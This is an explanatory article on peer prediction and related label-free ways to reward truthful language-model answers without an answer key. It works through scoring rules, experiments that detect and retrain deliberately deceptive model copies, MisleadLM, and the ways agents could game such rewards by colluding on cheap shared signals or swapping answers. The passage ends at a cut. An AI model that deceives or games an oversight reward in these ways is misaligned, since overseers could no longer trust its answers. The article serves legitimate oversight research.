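# Peer Prediction Compared with Debate, Truth Probes and Majority Voting as Ways to Reward Truth without Labels

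## Rewarding true answers that no one can check

Label-free methods score or select an AI model's answers without access to the correct ones. Researchers develop them mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people now ask these models questions that no one available can reliably check. The main families are peer prediction, majority voting, consistency methods and debate. They use different sources of information about the truth, so when one fails on a question, another may still work.

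Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text. In later training it produces answers, each answer is given a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. A reward based on an answer key favours correct answers, but one based on human ratings favours answers the rater approves of, and these may not be correct once the rater can no longer tell. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on human labels imitated human mistakes, and models trained on human ratings became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

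Research mathematics quickly reaches problems that have no answer key. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first thought the model's proof for the second problem was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

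Mathematics is also the favourable case, since a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. About 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), leaving the rest for human readers to check. Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in the code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a medical judgement or a claim about whether an AI system has quietly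 broken the law.

The wider research programme is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes its central question as whether an overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. Two obvious approaches use none of the four families of methods. Developers can train a model on easy questions with known answers and hope that it also learns to answer hard ones correctly, or they can ask a second model to grade the first. The second approach needs a strong and trustworthy grader. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that such grades were worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the grader's size.

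Researchers test label-free methods on questions whose answers they know, hiding the answers from the method and using them only to score it. Qiu and colleagues did this with 37,079 questions from 85 domains. The procedure is sound for those questions, but it cannot show how a method performs on a different kind of question, where no one has the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may fail there without anyone noticing until the damage is serious. Researchers are therefore interested in why a method should find the truth, as well as how it scores on a benchmark.

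### Where each family gets its information about the truth

Peer prediction uses a question, several agents' answers, and a predictor model that estimates how likely one agent's answer is given another's. An agent gets a higher reward when its answer helps predict the others' answers. Information about the truth comes from the agents' private knowledge. They have all learned about the same world, so what one agent knows should bear on what the others know.

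Majority voting takes many answers to the same question, often repeated samples from a single model, and either selects the most frequent answer or rewards every sample that matches it. If wrong answers vary while right ones match, the most frequent answer is probably right. Qiu and colleagues note that, in practice, voting needs answers short enough to match, and that two voters who disagree produce only a tie.

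Consistency methods look for a consistent way to label a collection of statements true or false. Contrast-consistent search works on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. It fits a simple classifier, called a probe, that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite labels. Internal coherence maximization searches for labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. Both methods depend on truth being the most prominent property with this structure, but any property that a statement has and its negation lacks would fit as well.

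In debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question before a weaker judge, and the model that convinces the judge earns the reward. The method relies on the judge being able to follow objections it could not have found alone. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, the honest side has the advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines using the judge's verdict as a training reward in place of a human label.

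### Signals, games and scores

Comparing these methods requires a few concepts from game theory and information theory, starting with the difference between a *signal* and a *report*. A signal is what an agent privately perceives or believes about a question, and a report is the answer it gives. Suppose Ana eats at a new restaurant. Her opinion of the meal is her signal, and the review she posts is her report. The two may differ if the owner is her cousin. Qiu and colleagues call the signal an agent's "personal answer" and write it as A\*, with A for the report. An honest agent sets A = A\*, while a deceptive one transforms its signal into a different answer.

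It is not obvious what a language model's signal is. In many of their experiments, Qiu and colleagues run copies of the same model, prompt some to be honest and others to deceive, and treat the honestly prompted answer as the model's own. This is a workable stand-in for the signal, but it assumes that the honest prompt makes the model answer honestly.

When an agent's reward depends on what other agents do, the agents are playing a game. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because no single driver gains by moving to the right, and everyone driving on the right is another. When players hold private information, a strategy is a rule that assigns a report to each possible signal, and each player judges the rule by its expected payoff. An equilibrium of such strategies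 is called a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*.

In a *coordination game*, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, all players gain by matching one another, and what they match on matters less. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two friends bet ten pounds on a football match. A debate with a single winner is zero-sum, but simple schemes that pay agents for agreeing create coordination games. If a website paid reviewers whenever their ratings matched, giving every restaurant five stars would be an equilibrium, and the reviews would be worthless. A stable outcome like this, in which the reports are unrelated to the question, is called an *uninformative equilibrium*.

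A payment rule is *incentive compatible* when it makes honesty each participant's best strategy. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at £100. If the best rival bid is £80, an honest bid wins the painting for a gain of £20, while a bid of £70 loses the auction and gains nothing. If the best rival bid is £120, a bid of £130 wins the painting at a loss of £20, which an honest bid avoids. Whatever the rivals bid, no other bid does better than the honest one.

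Peer prediction offers a weaker guarantee under the same name. The theorem that Qiu and colleagues rely on assumes that all agents start with the same view of how their signals are related. Under that assumption, honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward. Each agent therefore does best by being honest *if the others are honest too*, but the theorem doesn't cover cases where several agents change strategy together.

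The *logarithmic scoring rule* gives a forecaster a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. The score is never above zero, and it is very low when the forecaster gave that outcome almost no chance. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. With logarithms to base 2, announcing 70% gives an expected score of about −0.88, compared with −1 for announcing 50% and about −1.10 for announcing 90%. Whatever the forecaster believes, announcing that belief gives the highest expected score, which is why the rule can elicit honest probabilities. In peer prediction, the forecaster is the predictor model, and the event it forecasts is another agent's answer.

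*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity tells about another. It equals the average improvement in the logarithmic score when a well-informed forecaster of the second quantity learns the first:

I(X; Y) = average of ( log p(y given x) − log p(y) )

In Ana and Ben's town, half the restaurants are good. Each judges a restaurant correctly four times out of five, and they err independently. Before reading Ana's honest review, a forecaster gives a 50% chance that Ben's will be favourable. If Ana's is favourable, the chance rises to 68%, because they agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The forecaster's expected score improves from −1 to about −0.90, so the mutual information between the reviews is roughly 0.1 bits. It is zero if both toss coins, and also if both always post five stars, because the forecaster can then predict Ben's review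 with certainty without reading Ana's.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both swap "good" and "bad" in their reviews. The mutual information stays at 0.1 bits, because each review predicts the other as well as before. Now suppose that both base their reviews on the colour of the awning instead of the food, and that the awning is red at half of the good restaurants and half of the bad ones. Their reviews then always agree, and the mutual information rises to a full bit, about ten times the figure for honest reviews. The awning is a *cheap shared signal*, a feature that all agents can see with little effort and can agree on without judging the truth. Mutual information measures only how the reports relate to each other, so linking it to the facts requires an assumption about where the reports came from.

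### Honest reports, true beliefs and good selections

"Getting the truth out of a model" can mean getting an honest report, a true belief or a good selection among answers, and the three are easily confused. For example, a quiz captain might ask five teammates for the capital of Australia. A teammate who thinks it is Sydney and says "Sydney" gives an honest report, because the answer matches their belief. A teammate who knows it is Canberra but says "Sydney", expecting the others to say so, has a true belief but gives a dishonest report. If the captain hears the five suggestions and writes down "Canberra", the captain has made a good selection without making any teammate more honest or better informed.

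Incentive compatibility concerns only whether reports are honest. In the theorem that Qiu and colleagues use, an agent is honest if it reports its own answer, right or wrong, and the theorem does not refer to the correct answer. People who sincerely believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, and say so, are honest by this definition. The paper's title refers to truthfulness, which is accurate in the older sense of not lying.

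One of their training experiments fits this reading. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to give deceptive answers, then trained it again using peer prediction scores as the reward. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The same training had little effect on a model that had not been trained to deceive. These results are roughly what one would expect from a reward that leads a model to report what it believes without making those beliefs more accurate, although a single experiment on small models cannot settle the matter.

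Voting and debate aim to select the right answer from those the participants offer. They don't need any individual answer to be honest, as long as the winning answer tends to be right, but they can't select a correct answer that no participant offers. Peer prediction can also be used for selection, because its scores rank the answers. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, larger models from the same family tended to score higher, but this result comes from particular models and questions, and the theorem does not guarantee it. Probes ignore the model's stated answer and try to read its belief from its activations. Even a perfect probe would return "Sydney" as the capital of Australia if the model believed that.

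True belief is the hardest of the three to obtain, and none of the four families supplies it directly. A model gets most of its beliefs from its training text. A label-free method can improve those beliefs only if developers use its selections as training rewards and the selections are right more often than the model was. If the selections are repeatedly wrong on the same questions, this training strengthens the error.

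## How peer prediction turns other agents' answers into a payment

Economists and computer scientists developed peer prediction long before anyone needed to reward language models. They wanted to pay people for rating products, reviewing restaurants and grading classmates' essays, tasks where an organiser can check a report only against other reports. The payment rules they proposed differ mainly in which kinds of dishonesty remain profitable.

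### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, gives an agent one point whenever its answer matches another agent's. If every agent answers "yes" to every question, each earns the point every time, and an agent that is the only one to switch to "no" earns nothing. Always answering "yes" is therefore an equilibrium. No outcome earns agents more, and honest answers earn less because honest agents sometimes disagree.

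Paying for agreement can also make an agent lie when everyone else is honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose reputation is excellent. She still expects the next customer to be happy, so if she is paid for agreeing with that customer, she has a reason to hide her bad experience.

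In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A rater likes a good product 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time, so raters like 65% of products overall. If a rater dislikes a product, the chance that the next rater will like it falls only to 54%, so she is still more likely to match the next rater's report by reporting "like".

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

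Miller and his co-authors' remedy was to pay for the prediction that a report implies. An organiser, whom they call the centre, knows the percentages above. When a rater reports, the centre works out how likely a second person, the reference rater, is to report "like". The answer is 71% if the first rater reported "like" and 54% if she reported "dislike". The centre then pays her the logarithmic score of that forecast:

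payment = log p(reference rater's report given her report)

A rater who disliked the product believes there is a 54% chance that the reference rater will like it. If she reports "dislike", the centre's forecast matches her belief, which gives her the highest expected score. With natural logarithms, she expects −0.69 from the honest report and −0.75 from the false one. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the centre's arithmetic and expects the reference rater to be honest.

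The centre can multiply all the payments by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing which report is best. Adding a large enough constant makes the payments positive, so people are willing to take part. Multiplying them can compensate for the effort of forming an opinion, or outweigh a conflict of interest. If Ana gains something by praising her cousin's restaurant, a large enough multiple makes honest reporting worth more to her than that gain, provided the centre can put an upper bound on it.

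Miller and colleagues published the final version in *Management Science* in 2005. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes their mechanism as the first to make truth-telling a strict equilibrium without verification. "Strict" means that an agent is worse off if it alone deviates.

However, it is also an equilibrium for every rater to report "like" regardless of their opinion. If the reference rater always reports "like", a rater earns log 0.71, or −0.34, by doing the same, and −0.62 by reporting "dislike". Honest raters average −0.63, so they would all earn more by always reporting "like". *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two agents answer a single yes-or-no question and report nothing else, every incentive-compatible rule has an uninformative equilibrium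 that pays more than honesty. Later designers therefore asked agents for either a second report or answers to more questions.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each respondent for an answer and for a forecast of how many other people will give each answer. The centre no longer needs to know any probabilities in advance, because it takes them from the forecasts. A respondent who gives answer k receives

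log( x̄ₖ / ȳₖ ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log( yⱼ / x̄ⱼ )

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of all respondents' forecasts of that share. The respondent's own forecast for answer j is yⱼ, and α is a positive weight. The first term is positive when the respondent's answer is *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than people collectively predicted. The second term rewards accurate forecasting, since it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

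Honest respondents expect their own answers to be surprisingly common because they treat them as evidence about what others will answer. In the product example, people who dislike the product forecast that 46% of raters will dislike it, while people who like it forecast 29%. Anyone who dislikes the product therefore expects the average forecast of "dislike" to be too low. In a very large group of honest raters, her expected first term is about +0.15 for reporting "dislike" and −0.19 for "like". For someone who likes the product, the figures are −0.34 for "dislike" and +0.04 for "like".

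If everyone reports "like" and forecasts that everyone will, both terms are zero. Honest respondents average about +0.08 on the first term, and their total stays above zero when α is below 1, so unanimity no longer earns more than honesty.

Asking for forecasts makes the survey more demanding. Kong (2019) notes in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of participants. Later versions work with small groups, but Shnayder and his co-authors think people are more likely to adopt mechanisms that need no forecasts, since most people reason badly about probabilities. "Surprisingly popular" voting also compares actual and predicted frequencies, and tries to find the correct answer when most people are wrong.

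### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed the need for forecasts by asking each agent many similar yes-or-no questions. As Shnayder and colleagues describe the rule, two agents earn a point if their answers match on a question they share. They lose a point if one agent's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. Matches between answers to different questions show how often the two would agree by chance. The agents don't know which questions will be used to add a point and which to subtract one.

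If two agents always say "yes", each gains one point for matching on the shared question and loses one point for matching across different questions, for a total of zero. Two agents that toss coins match half the time in both cases, so they also average zero. Honest raters in the product example match on 62.5% of shared products and 54.5% of mismatched pairs, so they average 0.08 points.

The same subtraction helps a rater who holds a minority opinion. If she disliked a product, she still thinks a peer will probably like it, but she puts the probability at 54% instead of the usual 65%. Her expected payment is therefore −0.11 for reporting "like" and +0.11 for reporting "dislike".

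With more than two possible answers, the rule can reward dishonesty again. Suppose two teachers grade essays from one to five. If one thinks an essay deserves a two, the other becomes more likely to give it a one, two or three. The teachers can then raise their payments by agreeing to report "one" for every essay they think deserves a one or a two. The original rule prevents this only if seeing one answer makes a peer less likely to give each of the other answers. Shnayder and his team checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

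Their alternative, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, counts two reports as matching if the signals behind them occur together more often than they would by chance. A one and a two may therefore already match, so the teachers gain nothing by reporting both as the same score. Honest reporting gets credit for every positive correlation and none of the negative ones, which is the most any strategy can achieve.

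The centre must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. If it doesn't, it can estimate this from half the questions and use the estimate to score the other half, but the guarantee is only approximate unless the number of questions is very large. The mechanism also can't distinguish between answers that correlate with the same set of peer answers. If "ape" and "monkey" are two such answers in a photo-labelling task, an agent who writes "monkey" for both earns as much as one who labels them correctly.

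### A payment worked out from a table

Kong removed the need to learn the pattern. Her rule needs only twice as many questions as there are possible answers, which means four for yes-or-no questions. The centre splits the questions into two batches, makes a table of how often each combination of answers occurs in each batch, and calculates each table's determinant. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is a × d − b × c.

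Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 questions of the form "Is this restaurant good?"

| Batch | Ana's report | Ben says "yes" | Ben says "no" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Questions 1–10 | "yes" | 4 | 1 |
| Questions 1–10 | "no" | 2 | 3 |
| Questions 11–20 | "yes" | 5 | 1 |
| Questions 11–20 | "no" | 1 | 3 |

The determinant for the first batch is 4 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 10, and for the second it is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. Ana and Ben each receive the product, 10 × 14 = 140. With more agents, each one receives the sum of its payments from being paired with each of the others.

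Suppose Ana answers "yes" every time while Ben's answers stay the same. In the first batch, the top row becomes 6 and 4 and the bottom row becomes 0 and 0. The determinant is 6 × 0 − 4 × 0 = 0, so the payment is also zero. It would be zero whatever Ben answered. If Ana tosses a coin instead, the payment may be positive or negative by chance, but its average is zero.

A determinant works here because it is zero when Ana's reports carry no information about Ben's. In that case Ben says "yes" equally often whichever answer Ana gives, so the two rows are proportional. The payment multiplies the determinants from two batches because a single determinant would be negative if Ana and Ben had opposite tastes, even though their answers would still be informative about each other. The product of two negative determinants is positive. Squaring a single determinant would also fix the sign, but it would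 pay agents who answer by coin toss for chance correlations.

Shannon's mutual information, defined in the previous section, has no equally simple payment. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that it is not a polynomial in the joint probabilities, so no estimate from a fixed number of questions is exactly right on average. Kong's payment can estimate the squared determinant without bias, up to a known scale factor, because the squared determinant is a polynomial in those probabilities.

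An unbiased payment can still be very noisy. With four questions, each batch contains two, and the payment can only be −1, 0 or 1. If Ana and Ben are honest and each judges four out of five restaurants correctly, as in the earlier example, they earn +1 about 6% of the time, −1 about 2% of the time and nothing otherwise. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies, among other things, how quickly this noise falls as agents answer more questions.

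### Why distorting a signal does not pay

The multi-question rules share a general argument for honesty. In the scheme of Kong and Schoenebeck, which *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) summarises, each agent's payment is the mutual information between its report and a peer's. The measure can be Shannon's or another one, such as the squared determinant, provided that processing a signal can never increase it. For Shannon's measure this property is the *data-processing inequality*:

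I(Ana's report; Ben's report) ≤ I(Ana's signal; Ben's report)

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict Ben's review and already knows what Ana thought of the meal. Reading her post would not improve the prediction, because the post depends only on her opinion and perhaps some private randomness. Her post therefore can't be more informative about Ben's review than her opinion is.

If Ana and Ben are honest, their reviews share about 0.10 bits of information. If Ana posts "good" for a quarter of the meals she thought were bad, they share only 0.06 bits. In the table for Ana's strategy, the probabilities of posting "good" and "bad" are 1 and 0 after a good meal, and 1/4 and 3/4 after a bad one, so the table's determinant is 1 × 3/4 − 0 × 1/4 = 3/4. Her strategy multiplies the determinant of the joint distribution by this number, which shrinks it to three quarters of its honest value. The expected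 payment depends on the square of that determinant, so it falls by 44%. No strategy table has a determinant with an absolute value above 1, and only tables that relabel the answers reach 1.

Applying the inequality twice shows more:

I(Ana's report; Ben's report) ≤ I(Ana's signal; Ben's report) ≤ I(Ana's signal; Ben's signal)

The first step shows that honesty pays Ana at least as much as any other strategy, whatever Ben does. Miller and his co-authors showed only that honesty is best when others are honest. The second step shows that no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest.

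Uninformative equilibria still exist under these rules. If Ben always answers "yes", Ana earns zero whatever she does, so the payment gives her no reason to prefer honesty to lying. If everyone always answers "yes", nobody gains by changing alone. The multi-question rules make this outcome pay less than honesty, but participants must still coordinate on being honest.

Researchers have applied both versions of the argument to language models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use Kong's determinant formula in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. Qiu and colleagues use a predictor model's log-probabilities, whose expected improvement equals Shannon's mutual information when its estimates are right.

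### What the argument assumes

The inequality holds only if Ana's report is related to Ben's solely through her signal about the question. If the two can talk, they can agree in advance on a list of random-looking answers that vary from question to question, and their reports will match perfectly. Kong cites a simpler scheme, in which participants answer according to the first letter of each question without reading the rest. The first letter is a shared signal that takes little effort to read, and subtracting chance agreement does not remove the reward for using it.

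These mechanisms also depend on assumptions about the agents' beliefs and the questions. Miller's mechanism needs a prior that the raters share and the centre knows, and Prelec's needs one that the respondents share. Kong's lets agents hold different priors, but each agent must have the same expectations about every question before seeing it and apply the same strategy to all of them. Suppose a batch mixes questions about recipes and law, and both agents always say "yes" to recipes and "no" to law. Their answers are perfectly correlated in the pooled table and earn a high payment, even though neither agent has judged any individual question.

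Raters must also be able to report their full signal. Suppose Ana finds meals excellent, acceptable or bad, but can post only "good" or "bad". The honest post for an acceptable meal is presumably "good". If Ben posts "bad" for acceptable meals, "bad" predicts his review better and pays Ana more. Miller and his co-authors proved that a centre can choose reporting categories that keep raters honest when there are only two types of product, but left more complicated cases open.

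Even if all these conditions hold, connecting the payment to the truth takes a further assumption. Kong's is that, once the true answer is fixed, the agents' errors are independent. The expected payment between two agents is then proportional to q₁ × q₂, where each q measures how strongly that agent's reports are related to the true answers. If a third reviewer, Cara, joins in, Ana's total minus Ben's is proportional to

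(q_Ana × q_Ben + q_Ana × q_Cara) − (q_Ana × q_Ben + q_Ben × q_Cara) = (q_Ana − q_Ben) × q_Cara

As long as Cara's reports contain some information, the better-informed of the other two earns more on average. The payments can then rank the agents by quality without an answer key. Agents that make the same mistakes violate the assumption, and those mistakes raise their payments just as shared knowledge would.

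### When everyone swaps "true" and "false"

Suppose every agent reports "false" when it believes "true", and "true" when it believes "false". Two reports match exactly when the honest reports would have matched, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments stay the same. In the worked table, the two rows swap, and so do the two columns. The first batch now has 3 and 2 in its top row and 1 and 4 in its bottom row, so its determinant is still 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10. The second determinant is still 14, so the payment is still 140. Mutual information doesn't change either, as in the earlier example of swapped reviews. The truth serum's payments are also unchanged if respondents swap their forecasts along with their answers.

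Under Kong's rule, an agent can swap alone without lowering its payment. If only Ana swaps, the determinants become −10 and −14, and their product is still 140. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an agent that swaps alone among honest peers loses money, so the agents would have to swap together.

Shnayder and his co-authors doubt that swapping is a concern in practice, since it takes coordination and pays no more than honesty. That is reasonable for survey respondents with no motive to reverse their answers. It is less reassuring when agents have their own motive to swap, because the payments give them no reason to stop.

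The 2005 mechanism is a partial exception. In the product example, raters who all swap their answers average −0.76 instead of −0.63, because the centre knows that "like" should be the more common report. This protection disappears if the two answers are equally common. Later mechanisms work without the centre's prior knowledge, so they lack the information that could reveal a swap. Likewise, Kong's measure of quality gives a reviewer who is always wrong the same score as one who is always right.

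## Peer prediction applied to language models

Economists designed most of these payment rules for short answers such as "yes" or "like". Language models write long answers, and two long answers almost never match word for word. But a language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, including another model's answer. It can therefore serve as Miller's centre by estimating how likely one agent's answer is, given another's.

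### From answers to a training reward

In the slides for their conference talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce peer prediction with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds one turn to the three you would expect from the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say three, but someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. Predicting other people's answers well is therefore a sign of expertise.

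Rewarding agents for their predictions would not make their answers honest, though, because an agent could predict the others' answers carefully and then answer the question at random. The method avoids this by collecting only answers from the agents and leaving the predictions to a separate model.

The predictor model reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt gives three earlier questions with both students' answers, followed by a new question with Alice's answer alone. Alice is the *source* and Bob is the *target*. The researchers then feed in Bob's actual answer and record the probability that the predictor model assigns to it. They repeat this with a prompt that leaves Alice out, and subtract:

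Alice's score = log Pr(Bob's answer given Alice's answer) − log Pr(Bob's answer)

Suppose Bob says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the predictor model gives his answer a probability of 40% without seeing Alice's. If Alice also says "Canberra" and seeing her answer raises the probability to 60%, she scores log₂(0.6/0.4), or about +0.58. If she says "Sydney" and the probability falls to 20%, she scores −1. Every participant takes both roles in turn, and its final score combines its scores from all the rounds in which it was the source, as Alice is here.

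For training, Qiu and colleagues rank the answers to each question by score and pair the highest with the lowest. They then apply direct preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

The answers in their experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the few words of the conclusion. The method might therefore reward an answer for resembling the others in style. To check, the researchers mixed honest and deceptive models from three different families in equal numbers, and found much the same pattern of results as with copies of one model.

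### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem's guarantee of honesty requires the predictor model to share the participants' view of how their signals are related. The predictor must also report its probabilities honestly, so the theorem's setup rewards it with a logarithmic score. The experiments omit this reward on the grounds that small models tend not to deceive. The theorem also assumes that agents maximise their scores, either because developers trained them to or because they reason about the score while answering. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from theory alone, one would expect the scores to work only on models trained with them.

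The same assumptions limit what the score can do with two participants. If all the predictor model's probabilities come from one joint distribution, then

log Pr(Bob given Alice) − log Pr(Bob) = log Pr(Alice given Bob) − log Pr(Alice)

because both sides equal the logarithm of Pr(Alice, Bob) / (Pr(Alice) × Pr(Bob)). Alice and Bob would earn the same score on every question, even if one of them were lying. An ideal predictor model could separate them only by how well each predicts a third agent. When an honest model outscores a deceptive one in a test with two participants, the gap must come from something outside the theorem, such as the predictor model's errors or the example answers in its prompt.

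The second theorem lets the agents hold different views. It assumes that the priors of participants and predictor models are independent draws from one population, and that they vary only within limits. One constant, I₀, bounds how much one agent's answer can change the log-probability of another's. Another, L₀, bounds how far two priors can disagree about the log-probability of an answer. The guarantee holds if the number of participants and the number of predictor models are each at least

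16 (I₀ + L₀)/ε × log( (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ )

where |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can then expect to gain more than ε by being the only one to abandon honesty. The proof uses a slightly different score, which averages the predictor models' probabilities before taking logarithms.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and each question has four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many predictor models. If an answer can instead be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, an example the paper uses, the figure rises to about 1.6 million, and larger constants would raise it further. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But the training experiment used four participants and one predictor model, so the theorem does little to explain its success.

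Neither theorem rewards an agent for information that nobody else has. Suppose Alice alone knows that a restaurant's chef left yesterday. Mentioning this doesn't help anyone predict Bob's review, so she gains nothing from it. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that an agent can never be sure it is the only one to know something, but they describe this as a heuristic. This limitation matters most when a model has discovered something new, which is also when a label-free reward would be most useful.

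### Training a deceptive model to be accurate again

In the training experiment described in the introduction, the participants were four copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size of each copy. Qiu and colleagues used 50,000 answers to make Llama deceptive and 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers to retrain it. They split their questions evenly between training and testing.

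The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge model, even when the judge was Mistral-7B. A very small model provided a useful reward even though it could not have answered many of the questions itself.

However, three of the four participants were honest, so the lowest-scoring answer was probably often the deceptive copy's. The experiment is good evidence that the score can identify one deceptive copy among honest copies of the same model, but weaker evidence that it can separate right answers from wrong ones when every participant is honest. Developers face this second problem with a model that nobody has trained to deceive.

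### Why a weaker predictor model can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive answers without further training. Their predictor models had 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and their participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. The participants in each test were copies of one model and differed only in their prompts. The deceptive prompt asked for false but extremely convincing answers, and a filter removed any admission that an answer was false.

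In the main tests, the scores identified deception better as the participants grew larger relative to the predictor model. The method still worked when participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size. The pattern also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that other researchers had trained on human ratings and that had learned to mislead people without being told to.

The researchers explain this by comparing the predictor model to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness adds little, honest or not, while a weak juror has to rely on the witness. Suppose a strong predictor model gives Bob's correct answer a probability of 90%, which rises to 95% if Alice is honest and falls to 85% if she lies. Her score is about +0.08 for honesty or −0.08 for lying. If a weak predictor model starts at 25% and moves to 60% or 10%, her score is about +1.26 or −1.32.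 The gap between her honest and dishonest scores is much wider with the weak model, so a lie is easier to spot.

This explanation is plausible, but it can't hold for every weak model. A predictor model that did not understand Alice's answer at all would give Bob's answer the same probability whether or not it had seen Alice's. The explanation also assumes that Bob is usually honest, and the scores sometimes favoured deception when at least half the participants were deceptive.

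A further test compared one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, question by question. The results were less regular than the main trend:

| Predictor model | Participants | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---:|
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80% |
| SmolLM-360M | SmolLM-360M | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81% |
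| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% |

The best result in this selection comes from a predictor model larger than the participants, and the worst, which is below chance, comes from a smaller one. Size evidently isn't the only thing that matters when choosing a predictor model. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method would use a few labels.

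### Good in mathematics, poor in general knowledge

A score can identify deceptive answers without being a reliable guide to accuracy. To test the second property, Qiu and colleagues compared the average scores of three sizes of Llama with their accuracy in 85 subject domains. The overall correlation was 0.50, but it varied widely between subjects:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
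|---|---:|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. The figures for single subjects are uncertain because each covers only some of the domains and only three models. Larger models also tend to be more accurate and score higher, which could explain part of the positive correlations. The difference between mathematics and general knowledge is still large enough to take seriously.

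The researchers found a similar divide in deception, and suggest that this is because agents' priors differ less in science and mathematics. Another possible reason is that a correct derivation contains many steps that help predict another correct derivation, while mistakes can vary widely. A general knowledge question often has one popular wrong answer, which is just as easy to predict as the right one. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer could not safely assume that a score that works on mathematics would also work on history.

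### Paying models to judge another model's answers

Agents can also judge a proposed answer instead of writing their own, which brings the task back to a choice between two labels. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a single model may give one answer to a question but accept a different one when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. It turns these two ways of using the model into two players, a *generator* and a *discriminator*.

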